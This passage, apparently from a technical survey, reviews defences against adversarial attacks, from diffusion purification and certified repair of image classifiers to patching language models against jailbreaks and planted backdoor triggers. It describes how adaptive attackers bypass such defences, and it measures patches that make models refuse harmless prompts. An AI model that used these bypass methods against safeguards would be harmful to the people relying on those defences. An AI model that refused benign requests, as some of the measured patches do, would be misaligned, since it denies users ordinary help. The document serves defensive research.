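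Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker with full knowledge would defeat the defence, since an attack aimed at the reformer and classifier together fooled the reformer every time. They proposed keeping the autoencoders' parameters secret and adding randomness. In their test, they trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random as the reformer. Accuracy under attack was then about 81%. But the attacker targeted only one autoencoder. The resulting images nearly always fooled that autoencoder but failed about 92.5% of the time against the other seven. A random pick avoids the targeted autoencoder seven times in eight, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is about 81%. The test does not show what happens when an attacker tries to fool many autoencoders at once.

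Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried exactly that. Their attacker knows the classifier's parameters and MagNet's design but not the defender's autoencoders, which is the setting in which Meng and Chen had claimed security. The attacker trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

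Here $R_j$ is a reformer, $D_j$ a detector's score and $\tau_j$ its threshold, while $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. The formula sums the combined loss used against detectors over many practice copies of the defence. The practice detectors were stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the defender's too.

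The attack succeeded against MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet did make the attacker change the images more. The average distance between original and altered images rose from 1.64 without a defence to 2.25 with MagNet on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, an increase of roughly a third to a half.

In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN, which repairs images with a generative network. The adversarial images' average distance from the originals was 4.3 before repair and 5.8 after. The repair also made faint lines from the attack more pronounced. The cleaning module is itself a neural network, so an attacker can find inputs that it handles wrongly.

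### Repair with a masked autoencoder

*Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) proposed DRAM, a defence that computes a separate correction for each image. A masked autoencoder hides random patches of an image and predicts them from the rest. When trained on clean images, it predicts badly on images an attacker has altered, so its prediction error $L_{mse}$ can serve as a detection score. DRAM compares the errors with those on clean images using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

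On ImageNet, DRAM detected about 82% of adversarial images, averaged over eight attacks, at a false positive rate of 20%. Few services could accept rejecting one in five legitimate images. Feature squeezing, one of the baselines, caught less than 3% of the images from each attack at the same false positive rate. Flagging 20% of images at random would have caught about 20% of them, so the comparison with feature squeezing makes DRAM look better than it is.

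For repair, DRAM looks for a small correction $\delta_{rev}$ that makes the image $u$ easier to predict:

$$\delta_{rev}(u) = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{mse}(u+\delta).$$

The repair step finds the correction by projected gradient descent, the method attackers use to find perturbations. Against one such attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, repair raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 0% to 21.3%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 20.4% without repair and 23.2% with it.

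Tsai and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker wants the classifier to be wrong while the masked autoencoder finds the image normal, and so maximises

$$L_{ce}(u,y) - \lambda L_{mse}(u),$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the classifier's error on the true label $y$. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 6, the attack on the classifier grew weaker. Tsai and colleagues concluded that fooling both networks together is difficult and that DRAM is robust against adaptive attacks.

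The test is too weak for that conclusion. Both terms are computed on $u$, the image before repair, whereas the deployed classifier receives $u+\delta_{rev}(u)$. An attacker who wants the repaired image to be misclassified should maximise

$$L_{ce}\big(u+\delta_{rev}(u),\,y\big)$$

and take the gradient through the steps that compute the correction. Because the masks are random, the attacker should also average over many of them. Later work on a related defence suggests that this matters a great deal. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found that attacks on such optimisation-based repair gave severely inflated robustness figures when they did not differentiate properly through the repair loop. DRAM's results are good evidence about attackers who do not know it is there. They say little about attackers who do.

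### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the suspect image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time $t^*$ increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

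The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small, precise pattern while leaving enough of the larger shapes for the model to rebuild the picture. With a common noise schedule and $t^*=0.1$, $\alpha$ is about 0.90. For pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the largest change an attacker limited to 8/255 can make.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow more alike as noise is added. This doesn't guarantee that any particular image recovers its correct label, and too much noise also destroys the content that identifies the object. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, first rose and then fell as the noise level $t^*$ increased. The best $t^*$ lay between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

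In the original results on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.6% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture reached 65.2%. DiffPure was also more accurate against attacks not seen in training. Against an attack that slightly warps the image, it scored 55.0%, while a classifier trained against small changes to individual pixels scored 4.8%.

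A year later, Lee and Kim (2023) repeated the tests with better gradients in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Under projected gradient descent, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with the gradient method that Nie and colleagues had used and 46.8% with Lee and Kim's. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers the cleaned image to stay close to the input, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. Under the older attack, one version of this steering had seemed almost harmless, with 74.0% robust accuracy compared with 75.2% without steering. Under the new attack, the figures were 6.9% and 38.4%, so a designer relying on the older test could have unknowingly picked the worst version.

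### Why these defences look stronger than they are

To attack a purifier and classifier together, the attacker needs to know how a change in the original image affects the final label. If purification takes $N$ steps and $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of step $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_N^\top \,\nabla_{\hat{x}} L ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the purified image. DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps at $t^*=0.1$, each a pass through a large network. Ordinary software keeps the intermediate results of every step in memory, which quickly becomes impractical. The product may also shrink towards zero or grow without limit, an obstacle that *DiffAttack* (2023) lists alongside memory and randomness.

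Researchers therefore used shortcuts. The crudest runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as though the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This works fairly well for JPEG compression or blurring, whose output resembles the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make much larger changes, even to clean images, so the shortcut gives the attacker a poor estimate of the gradient. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shorter version of the purifier, with fewer and larger denoising steps.

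A better option is checkpointing, which stores the image after each step and recomputes everything else when needed. It gives exact gradients if the code is right. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, rounding probably caused the backward calculation to query the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward one. Others ignored the gradient that passes through steering like GDMP's. Such mistakes make the attack fail more often, so the defence looks more robust than it is.

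Randomness causes a different problem, because the purifier draws new noise every time and a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws, since an average over only a few is unreliable. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10, where 20 had been common. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and combined full gradients with many draws. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that averaging can itself weaken an attack, because different draws may require conflicting changes to the input.

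Randomness also distorts the scoring. Most early studies purified each finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier was right. An image that fools the system 30% of the time will usually count as a success for the defence in a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 97% chance of fooling the system at least once. Wang and colleagues therefore counted an image as a failure for the defence if any of several purifications failed. Kassis and colleagues think even ten attempts may be too few for services such as spam filters, where senders can keep trying.

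The remaining protection seems to come more from randomness than from cleaning. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested these purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that they rely on randomness to evade effective attacks and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation.

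Purification is supposed to pull every input back towards natural images. Kassis and colleagues argue that the purifying network has flaws, as any network does, and that an attack with accurate gradients exploits them to make the purifier itself produce images that the classifier gets wrong. The same thing happened to APE-GAN, which had a much less capable generator.

### Comparison with adversarial training

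Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, with the same classifier architecture and a limit of 8/255, shows how much the ranking depends on the attack:

| Defence | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim's own purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

Adversarial training leads by at least seven percentage points when comparing the lower figure in each row. DiffPure looks as robust under AutoAttack, but that attack, which became the standard for testing adversarially trained classifiers, turned out to be the weaker one against randomised defences such as DiffPure. The adversarially trained classifier's score, which had been 65.2% in Nie and colleagues' test, also held up better on retesting.

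Nie and colleagues reported that purification and adversarial training work better together, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Adding a purifier lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% when the purifier used more noise.

Later tests lowered the purifiers' figures further. In the 2025 version of their work, Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and tested several purifications of each image, and robustness fell below 17.2%. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a purifier with nine steps, few enough to compute the whole gradient. The test was small, starting with 64 correctly classified images. Worst-case scoring is stricter than the scoring in the table, and some of the drop comes from the purifier's randomness, which occasionally spoils a clean image. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting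 the same image to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, which always gives the same answer.

Kassis and colleagues also tried to strengthen the defence by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. This kept some robustness against attacks with a strict size limit. They then attacked the defence with a technique adapted from image watermark removal, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels instead of large changes to single ones. This reduced robustness to about 0%, even with the vote. The result is not directly comparable with the table because the perturbations are of a different kind.

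Newer purifiers have not settled the matter. Wesego and Rooshenas combine a heavily denoised estimate $u_c$, which keeps the overall structure, with a lightly denoised one $u_f$, which keeps detail. Their method, TARO, repeatedly moves the image towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f-u_c),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore. They tested it with gradients through the whole procedure and with the attack from *DiffBreak*, and report improvements over earlier purifiers when the limit applies to each pixel. Limits on total distance proved harder. *NADD* (2026), another diffusion purifier, follows Lee and Kim's protocol, with approximate gradients and 20 random draws, so its results may not survive the stricter tests. Exact testing remains difficult, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still names memory and unstable random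 results as the main obstacles.

The same weakness appears outside image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied AI agents that look at web-shop pages where the seller may have tampered with the images. When sellers did not know the defence, agents that compressed the images as JPEGs were right 40.0% of the time. This fell to 8.3% when sellers knew about the compression and designed their attacks to work despite it. For agents that added random noise instead, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test with informed sellers covered only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than its margins of error.

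### Costs and guarantees

Input repair changes harmless images too. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.0% to 89.0% when $t^*$ rose from 0.075 to 0.1. Purification can still reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure classified 67.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 64.0% for the most robust adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same study.

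DiffPure takes much more computing time. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at $t^*=0.1$. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at $t^*=0.15$, 276 times as long as without the defence. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out real-time use, though they expected faster sampling methods to help. Averaging over several purifications multiplies the computing time again. Lee and Kim found that 40 runs per image recovered about eight percentage points of clean accuracy at a high noise level but left robust accuracy roughly unchanged.

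One form of input repair does come with a mathematical guarantee. It builds on randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, no change to the image smaller than

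$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in total distance can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, which is not enough to overturn a clear majority. Since $p$ has to be estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoiser, which can be a diffusion model, in front of the classifier. The robustness proof treats the two as a single unknown function, so it holds even if the attacker knows every parameter of the denoiser and has perfect gradients. DiffPure also begins by adding noise, but it classifies only one purified copy, so there is no majority vote to certify.

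The guarantee covers only small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified distance is 0.32 when $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, more than five times as far. Raising $\sigma$ increases the certified distance if $p$ stays the same, but the added noise makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

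Kassis and colleagues add that certification requires thousands of noisy copies per input. At DiffPure's speed of ten seconds a copy, even one thousand would take almost three hours, so a practical system needs a much faster denoiser. They also point out that some changes too subtle for people to notice exceed the certified distance.

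## Repairing the model: patches, added modules and retraining

Model repair changes the classifier or adds a module to it, whereas detectors and purifiers leave it unchanged. The repairer starts with a trained network and a list of inputs it misclassifies. The repaired network should classify those inputs correctly and behave as before on everything else. Ideally, it also resists attacks similar to the ones on the list.

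Adversarial training from the start exposes the network to attacks throughout training, which takes the full training set and a lot of computing time. But someone repairing a network already in use may have only a few dozen failures to work from. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) point out in *NNrepair* that retraining may also produce a network quite different from the original, which wastes the effort of the first training.

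### Changing the weights

NNrepair treats a network like a program with a bug, looking for the faulty part and changing it as little as possible. Each unit in the layer under repair is either on or off for a given input, and inputs of one class tend to share a pattern of active units. If the network misclassifies a 7, NNrepair treats the units that deviate from the usual pattern for 7 as possibly faulty. Among the connections into those units, it selects the ones that carry more signal on failing inputs than on correct ones.

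NNrepair adds an unknown correction to each suspect weight and passes the resulting equations to a constraint solver. The solver looks for values that correct the network's output on the failing inputs and preserve its behaviour on the inputs it already classifies correctly. In a demonstration network with four hidden units, changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches off one unit, which corrects a misclassified input without changing the labels of the four inputs that were already correct. For larger networks, NNrepair changes only one layer, solves for each class separately and combines the results.

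Usman and colleagues report gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 of up to 45.56 percentage points for networks trained on poisoned data, but at most 10.40 points on adversarial images. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that repair is harder for adversarial examples because they mix features in intricate ways, so weight changes based on a few samples generalise poorly.

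A repaired network can itself be attacked. Chi and colleagues tested PRDNN, an earlier method that repairs one layer by linear programming, on 1,000 adversarial digits with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel. PRDNN corrected all 1,000, and the repaired network also correctly classified 90.3% of further adversarial images from the same neighbourhoods. But AutoAttack, run on the repaired network, found a new adversarial example near each of the 1,000 original digits.

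### PatchPro: a small network for each known failure

PatchPro, the method that Chi and colleagues propose, leaves the original network $N$ unchanged. Each failure on the list is an altered version of some clean image $x_i$. Its neighbourhood $B(x_i,r)$ contains every image that differs from $x_i$ by at most $r$ at each pixel. PatchPro trains a small patch network $P_i$ for each neighbourhood, and an external indicator checks which neighbourhoods, if any, contain a new input. The repaired network is

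$$F(x)=\begin{cases} N(x)+\displaystyle\sum_{i:\,x\in B(x_i,r)}P_i(x) & \text{if } x \text{ lies in a known neighbourhood,}\\[2ex] N(x)+\displaystyle\sum_{j\in\tau(x)}P_j(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each output is a list of scores, one per label, so a patch raises some and lowers others. The rule $\tau$ chooses patches for unfamiliar inputs.

Training a patch on sampled attacks would leave open whether some other attack succeeds. PatchPro instead uses DeepPoly, a formal verification tool that computes bounds on what a network can output over a whole region. If $c$ is the correct label, DeepPoly finds for each wrong label $\ell$ a linear function such that

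$$F(x)_\ell-F(x)_c\le \alpha_\ell^\top x+\beta_\ell \quad\text{for every } x\in B(x_i,r).$$

The left side is the wrong label's lead over the correct one. The right side is easy to maximise, because each pixel simply takes whichever end of its range makes the sum larger. The training loss adds up these maxima and ignores negative ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell\neq c}\max\big(0,\;\alpha_\ell^\top x_i+\beta_\ell+r\|\alpha_\ell\|_1\big),$$

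where $\|\alpha_\ell\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the loss is zero, even the upper limit on each wrong label's lead is at most zero. No image in the neighbourhood can then give a wrong label a higher score than the correct one, however the attacker finds it.

An invented example has an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and a radius of 0.1. If the bound for the only wrong label is $2x_1-3x_2+0.3$, its largest value is $2(0.6)-3(0.4)+0.3=0.3$, so the loss is 0.3 and the repair isn't proved. If training the patch lowers the constant from 0.3 to −0.1, the largest value becomes −0.1, the loss is zero, and the repair is proved for the whole square around the image. A positive loss doesn't mean that an attack exists, since the bound may be loose. In that case PatchPro cuts the region in two and tries to prove the repair on each half, which usually gives tighter bounds.

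Earlier methods with proofs checked the corners of the region, which double in number with every added pixel, but PatchPro avoids this. On MNIST, Chi and colleagues repaired three networks with 50 to 1,000 adversarial images at limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Every repaired network classified all of those images correctly, with no loss of accuracy on clean test images. AutoAttack found no adversarial example in any repaired neighbourhood, as expected from the proof. Repairing 1,000 neighbourhoods took 12 to 21 minutes.

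A patch can satisfy the proof without recognising anything. Each patch serves one neighbourhood, where only one label is correct, so it could reach zero loss by adding a large constant to that label's score whatever the image. The indicator would then determine the label by checking whether the input is close to $x_i$. This check is reliable because the defender has stored $x_i$ and can measure its distance from any input, altered or not. The guarantee holds only for attacks on images the defender has already stored, and a new photograph will almost never lie that close to one of them.

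### Repair in feature space

DeepPoly's bounds grow looser with each layer, and computing them for a deep network takes too much time and memory. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Chi and colleagues therefore attached the patches near the end of the network. These patches take as input the features that earlier layers extract, so verifying them requires knowing which features the images in $B(x_i,r)$ can produce. The researchers estimated this by attacking the network many times and drawing the smallest box around the features of the resulting images.

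With this estimate, the repair is no longer proven, because an attacker may find an image within the permitted limit whose features fall outside the box. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that repair in feature space has no guarantee, although their abstract mentions provable repair on "multiple high-dimensional datasets". Among the image datasets, only MNIST has a guarantee.

The measured results were still perfect. PatchPro corrected every listed image on both datasets without reducing clean accuracy, and AutoAttack failed in all the repaired neighbourhoods. Chi and colleagues then attacked 10,000 test images that were not on the repair list:

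| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| WRN101-2 | Tiny ImageNet | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| ResNet152 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.2% | 68.2% |

The CIFAR-10 figures were the same at 4/255 and 8/255, whether the repair used 50 images or 1,000. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained classifier kept 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the same attack. It would be remarkable if a repair using 50 images could completely protect a whole test set when years of work on adversarial training had not come close.

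### The choice of patch depends on detection

The explanation is the rule $\tau$. For an input outside the known neighbourhoods, PatchPro applies all the patches trained for the label that the original network predicts. In the test, it chose the patches based on each clean image and kept them for every altered version. Chi and colleagues present this as setting up the defence before an attack occurs. A deployed system would not have the clean image, since it receives only what the attacker sends.

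Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the original network classifies it as a dog. No stored image is nearby, so PatchPro uses the original network's prediction and adds the patches for "dog", which were trained to raise that label's score. The repaired network will probably answer "dog" too, perhaps with more confidence than before, even though the attacker only had to fool the original network. In the published test, the rule for choosing patches always used the prediction for the clean image, so patches that strongly favour their own label would be enough to produce the scores in the table.

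Some evidence suggests that the patches do work this way. In feature space, the training loss can fall below zero, so training keeps increasing the correct label's lead. When Chi and colleagues replaced the patches with a single one for all images, it corrected only 8% to 18% of the listed CIFAR-10 failures. A patch that favoured one of the ten labels regardless of the image would correct about 10%.

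Chi and colleagues list wrong patch choices as a limitation. For adversarial inputs, they suggest using a separate detector, based on mutated copies of the network, to recognise the attack and recover the correct label. But their experiments don't include the detector, and detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. A detector that could reliably recover the correct label would also make the patches unnecessary, because the system could return that label.

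The patches suit problems in which the input alone shows whether the repair is needed. Chi and colleagues also repaired 35 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each of which violated a safety rule for a specified range of inputs. PatchPro corrected all the violations and did not change the networks' answers on any of the other test inputs. The indicator only has to check whether the current input is in the specified range, but no such check identifies an adversarial image.

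### A learned prefix for language models

PatchPro's proof has no direct counterpart for jailbreaks, which have no original input and no size limit to define a neighbourhood. Repairs to language models therefore rely on tests. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose a patch that a vendor could send to customers between major releases. The patch is a sequence of 50 "virtual tokens" that the customer's system places before every prompt. A language model turns each ordinary token into a list of numbers before processing it. Virtual tokens are also lists of numbers, but training can set them to any values, so they need not correspond to any word. For Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the patch has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

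The vendor trains the patch with a safer reference model, whose answers are enough. The weights of the model under repair stay fixed. In the first stage, the patch $P$ learns to make the model imitate the reference model's answers $y$ to prompts $x$ by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p\big(y\mid [P;x]\big).$$

The second stage compares a safe answer $y_w$ from the reference model with an unsafe answer $y_l$ from the unpatched one, and minimises

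$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid[P;x])}{p(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid[P;x])}{p(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the patch makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. Arif and colleagues found that the first stage alone brought little safety and the second alone damaged the text, so they used both.

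They measured toxic output on prompts chosen to provoke it, and general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

| Model | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Instructing Llama-2-7B to generate safe responses lowered its toxic rate only to 83.1%. The patch reduced toxicity much more, but it also lowered Aya-23's score on the exam by over five points.

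Unlike most software patches, these interfere with one another. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the toxicity patch alone reduced the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. After Arif and colleagues trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, with some of the old examples mixed in, the rate rose to 58%. Training it again to refuse harmful requests raised it to 85%. Averaging three separately trained patches gave a toxic rate of 99% and fewer safe answers to harmful requests than using no patch. This experiment suggests that a vendor could not issue one patch after another and expect the earlier fixes to last, although Arif and colleagues call the patches "composable" in their abstract.

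For jailbreaks, Arif and colleagues tested a patch trained on refusals against three attacks, which they call adaptive. The attacks' success rate on three models fell from 100% to 0%. One attack, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite a failed request, but it was allowed only five queries. The second was a simplified version of the gradient method that normally needs 256,000 queries, and the third used fixed templates. Five queries are a weak test of a prefix that stays the same for every user. Arif and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

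The closest precedent for the learned prefix is RPO, a defensive prompt optimised with gradients, using known and automatically generated jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack it, and the attacks succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. A gradient attack succeeded on 96%. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with such prompts and without them. The learned prefix may do better because, unlike RPO, it does not consist of ordinary text, but the existing tests cannot show whether it does.

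### Repairing a backdoor from one report

A backdoor is a more promising target for repair than an ordinary jailbreak. The attacker plants it by poisoning a model's fine-tuning data. The model then refuses harmful requests as usual, except when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker must choose the trigger before the repair begins, and removing the backdoor should stop every attack that uses that trigger.

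Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, repair such a model from a single reported failure. The defender has the prompt, the unsafe answer, the model's weights and 300 clean examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones. Patcher first asks which tokens in the prompt made the unsafe answer likely. If the answer consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_M$ and $e_i$ is the list of numbers representing prompt token $i$, its score is

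$$S_i=\left\|\nabla_{e_i}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right)\right\|_2.$$

A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the probability of the answer. Patcher clusters the scores into a high and a low group and treats the tokens in the high group as the trigger. In tests with five kinds of backdoor, 81% to 91% of the selected tokens belonged to the trigger, and Patcher usually found more than 90% of the trigger's tokens.

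Patcher then inserts the suspected trigger at varying positions in the clean harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them with and without the trigger. Two terms in the loss penalise changes to the model's output probabilities, one on harmless prompts and the other on harmful prompts without the trigger. When Gao and colleagues left out the triggered examples in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time. When they left out the two penalties instead, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than guessing.

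The complete method reduced the backdoors' success rate on this model from 91–99% to at most 5%, and lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points on any of four ordinary tasks. Gao and colleagues also tried the learned prefix of Arif and colleagues on the same backdoors, but four of the five kinds still succeeded at least 90% of the time. That prefix contained no information about the trigger, so the result mainly shows that general training in refusal does not reliably remove a backdoor.

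Gao and colleagues went further than Arif's group in testing attackers who know the defence. Their five attackers moved the trigger around, broke it up with stray characters, replaced the phrase with a described situation, limited the backdoor to one type of harmful request, or combined two triggers. These backdoors worked 72% to 97% of the time before repair and 1% or 2% of the time after it. None of the attackers tried the obvious strategy of training the backdoor to keep the trigger's gradient scores low, which is equivalent to adding a detector's score to the attacker's loss. This might hide the trigger among ordinary tokens.

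Patcher removed the double trigger in two rounds, but Gao and colleagues also made the test easier by assuming that the reported prompt contained both triggers. If a report contained only one, the method would have no evidence about the other. Here too, the repair starts only after someone notices and reports an unsafe answer.

### Does a repair cover nearby attacks and spare harmless prompts?

A patch that passes its own test can still be a bad repair. It might block one wording of a harmful request but not a paraphrase, or refuse every question that mentions a weapon. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure both faults. They gave eight open models 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections and collected 6,380 answers that an automatic classifier marked as harmful. After ranking the answers and checking them by hand, they kept 50 clear failures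 for each model.

For every failure, a language model writes 19 harmful variants, including ten paraphrases, two translations and several with changed punctuation or spelling. It also writes ten harmless prompts, of which five keep the structure of the original request but change the subject to a harmless one, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question. The patched model is scored on the share of harmful prompts it refuses, including the original, and the share of harmless prompts it does not refuse.

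Canesse and colleagues tested four patches that work by activation steering, which adds a learned vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards refusal. AST applies the push to every prompt. CAST applies it only when the activations match a certain pattern, and AdaSteer varies its strength according to how harmful the prompt seems. AlphaSteer learns a push that is supposed to leave harmless prompts unaffected. These are the results for two of the four main models:

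| Patch | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless not refused | Llama 8B: MMLU change (points) | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless not refused | Gemma 4B: MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.00 |
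| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |

On Llama 8B, CAST barely changed the MMLU score but raised the refusal rate on harmless neighbours from 3% to 29%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. With AlphaSteer, by contrast, Gemma 4B still answered nearly all the harmless neighbours but scored ten points lower on MMLU. AlphaSteer's best result was on Qwen 3B, where the patched model refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and only 5.8% of the harmless ones.

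The harmless prompts that AlphaSteer refused on Llama 8B mostly had the same structure as the harmful request, whereas CAST on Gemma 4B reacted more to the alarming words. Arif and colleagues ran MMLU only on their toxicity patches, and a jailbreak success rate of 0% could also result from a model refusing too much.

PatchBench is a static evaluation whose variants are written from a fixed template, so its scores for harmful prompts are optimistic estimates of protection against an attacker. Even these scores are not very reassuring, because a patch that refuses 88% of the variants still fails on about one in eight, and an attacker can keep trying.

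### Training the whole model against attacks

Developers can also train the language model to resist attacks, just as an operator can retrain a filter on new attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and MetaSecAlign does it for prompt injections. In both cases, the developers train the model on attacks generated by fixed rules and automated search. They hope that a model trained on enough varied attacks will also resist new ones.

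Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including both of these, with methods chosen for each target, and neither was robust. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Adversarial training gives image classifiers some lasting robustness. Language-model developers lack a comparably reliable way to search for attacks, so they have to train on whatever attacks they can collect or generate. An adaptive attacker can then search the finished model for attacks the training missed.

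## Classifiers that guard language models against jailbreaks

A guard classifier checks a language model's inputs or outputs without changing the model's weights. When attackers get past it, the developer can retrain the classifier, which is usually much smaller than the model it guards. The best-documented guard classifiers come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic published a first version in 2025 and a redesigned one in 2026.

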